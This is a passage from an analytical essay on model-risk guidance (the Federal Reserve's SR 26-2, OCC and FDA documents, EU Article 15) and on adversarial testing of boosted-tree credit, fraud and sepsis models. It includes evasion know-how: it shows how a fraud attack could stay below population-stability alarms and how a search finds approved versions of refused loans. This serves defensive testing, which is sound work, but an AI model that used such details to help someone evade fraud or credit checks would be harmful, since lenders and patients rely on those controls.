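Many papers on financial models still cite SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American supervisors issued in 2011, but the Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued the new guidance jointly with two other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners of credit-scoring models.

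The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to boosted trees. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It suggests testing models on new samples and later periods, comparing alternative assumptions, and critically assessing the quality of inputs, but it does not mention adversarial testing. Under the guidance, banks should also compare predictions with outcomes after launch and watch for deterioration.

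Supervisors also do not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The gap may narrow, since the OCC reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

American law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to show how they will handle security vulnerabilities, though it does not single out adversarial inputs. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software goes further by listing model evasion among the threats. It also recommends security testing suited to the model, including penetration tests and fuzz tests, which feed the software malformed inputs. A fuzz test might show that entering "abc" as a blood pressure crashes the software that calculates a sepsis score, but it would not find a lactate result that someone had changed to another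 valid value.

### A file for a credit model

Suppose a European lender uses boosted trees to decide on consumer loans. Article 15 largely leaves it to the lender to decide what evidence to provide, but the lender would at least need accuracy figures on recent loans and results for ordinary faults, such as a missing bureau record. To address attacks, it would also need a list of the fields an applicant can change, the arithmetic that links them, and a limit on the size of the changes in terms an outsider can judge, such as €2,000 of yearly income.

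The attack should then work on tree-based models and enforce those rules while it searches. It should start from applications that the model refused and count as successes only those that the model then approves. FraudBench has constraints that a lender could reuse, but it doesn't include a test like this of XGBoost.

In an invented example, the lender's search starts from 2,000 refused applications and finds a legal, approved version of 300. In 240 of those, the change includes a higher income. If the lender checks payslips before paying out, those 240 applicants would also need a forged document, and only the other 60 could succeed without one. A further check on the fields in those 60 applications might be a better measure than robust training, which could reduce accuracy across all honest applications. If the search instead found that no attack works because the influential fields all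 come from the credit bureau, that would support a claim that further measures are not "appropriate". The file should include the test as evidence for that claim.

Baviskar proposes that model-risk teams also receive confidence intervals, measures of calibration (how well predicted probabilities match observed rates), and a table of what errors cost at each cut-off. The cost table is useful because the cut-off decides which changes count as evasion. But the paper's formula for the best cut-off appears to have the two costs the wrong way round. It gives

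τ = c_FN / (c_FN + c_FP),

where c_FN is the cost of missing a borrower who will default and c_FP the cost of refusing one who would repay. If a missed default costs nine times as much as a wrongful refusal, the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.1, whereas the formula gives 0.9. The software finds its cut-off by comparing costs directly, so the slip need not affect the paper's results, but a lender that copied the formula would approve almost everyone.

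An American bank could follow the supervisors' guidance without testing its model against an attack. If it bought the model, it might also be unable to compute exact evasion distances, which requires access to the trees. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology. A bank without the trees would have to ask the vendor for the distances or make do with an attack that uses only the model's scores or decisions.

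### A file for a clinical score

A sepsis score built on boosted trees raises the same questions, but errors matter more here because they are more common than attacks. The FDA's order for Sepsis ImmunoScore already requires makers of similar software to study the effects of changed and missing inputs. To follow the agency's draft guidance, a maker would add a threat model that covers who can edit a value in the patient record or on its way to the cloud, and what trace the edit leaves.

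Comparing patients' minimal evasion distances with the normal error of each test could give evidence about both errors and attacks. Suppose the laboratory's lactate results are accurate to within 0.2. A patient whose category changes when lactate moves by 0.1 is at risk from routine error, which paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers. If the category changes only when lactate moves by 1.2, ordinary error in that test alone would not change it, but tampering or a typing mistake could. The maker would have to test missing values and combinations of small errors separately.

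None of this is standard procedure in Europe or the United States. A reviewer might accept random-error simulations like those for Sepsis ImmunoScore, reasoning that hardly anyone has a motive to attack the score.

### What organisations are known to do

The usual evidence that companies neglect adversarial testing is a 2020 interview study by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The study was small, covered machine learning in general, and predates most of the attacks on loan files and card payments described in earlier sections. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a comparable figure for tree ensembles in banks or hospitals.

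Some firms have tested these models against adversarial attacks. BGL BNP Paribas let researchers attack its tree-ensemble model for overdrafts, Feedzai's own staff attacked a fraud detector, and Sony's team submitted altered transactions to a live system. These firms chose to take part in published research, so their testing is weak evidence of what other firms do. Most firms plausibly do not test, since American bank guidance omits the subject and Article 15 does not yet apply, but this is an inference. Banks have little reason to publish their test results, so the public record would look much the same even if a fair number of banks did test.

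Research papers are the fuller record. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 24 present general methods, 19 concern cybersecurity, five concern finance, and five cover other subjects such as access control and connected devices. Medicine has no category of its own, though the general papers may use medical data.

The reviewers define eight practical considerations. They include an attack's success rate, cost and feasibility, as well as whether it transfers to other models, works against a defended model, and produces an altered record that an expert would find plausible. Judging by titles and abstracts, the reviewers found that 23 papers focus on feasibility, four on efficiency and one on plausibility.

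Fewer than half of the papers make feasibility a main theme, and the number of queries gets far less attention, although it could decide whether a card thief succeeds. The counts probably understate the amount of practical work, because a paper can enforce a loan file's rules without mentioning it in the abstract. The reviewers also excluded attacks made before the system turns raw data into features. Feedzai used this kind of attack, which is arguably the most realistic for payments.

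Of the 61 attacks in the papers, 58 target classification, so there is very little on models that predict an amount, such as the size of a loss. At least 19 of the attacks rely on gradients and would not work directly on a tree ensemble. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the papers appeared in 46 different venues and had no common benchmark. A supervisor who wanted to turn Article 15 into a standard test for boosted credit models would have to put together most of that test themselves.

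### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

A bank with a limited budget could reasonably give adversarial testing low priority. Feedzai's detector already missed much ordinary fraud, and hardening made it miss slightly more. Better features, faster card blocking or more investigators might stop more fraud for the same money. Lenders also face drift, where changes in the economy or the customers make an old model wrong, and hospitals face missing results and wrong units. These problems occur without an adversary, and no public study documents criminals computing adversarial inputs against a tree ensemble. On this view, the American guidance is right to concentrate on outcomes and monitoring.

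There is a strong argument against hardening every model, but it applies much less to testing. Testing can be quick, and it does not reduce the deployed model's accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged. It can also show that the cheapest remedy is an ordinary control, such as the payslip check.

Monitoring for drift is also a poor substitute, because an attack need not shift the data enough to show. A common measure, which Baviskar includes among the proposed tests, is the population stability index. It divides a field into bands and compares each band's old share of the records, p, with its new share, q:

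PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q).

Suppose 1.2% of payments are fraudulent, as in Feedzai's data, and fraudsters lower the amount in a tenth of those payments to evade the detector. This moves 0.12% of all payments from one amount band to the one below. If the upper band held 10% of payments and the lower band 20%, they now hold 9.88% and 20.12%, which gives a population stability index of about 0.00002. Analysts commonly treat anything under 0.1 as stable, so the attack would have to be far larger to set off an alarm.

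Comparing predictions with outcomes works better, because the bank eventually learns that it approved more fraud. But the bank can't tell from the higher total alone whether the cause is an attack or a new kind of ordinary fraud. A bank that had already attacked its own model would know where to look. In the toy detector, where the score jumps at €100, an unusual cluster of confirmed frauds between €95 and €100 would suggest that thieves had found the threshold.
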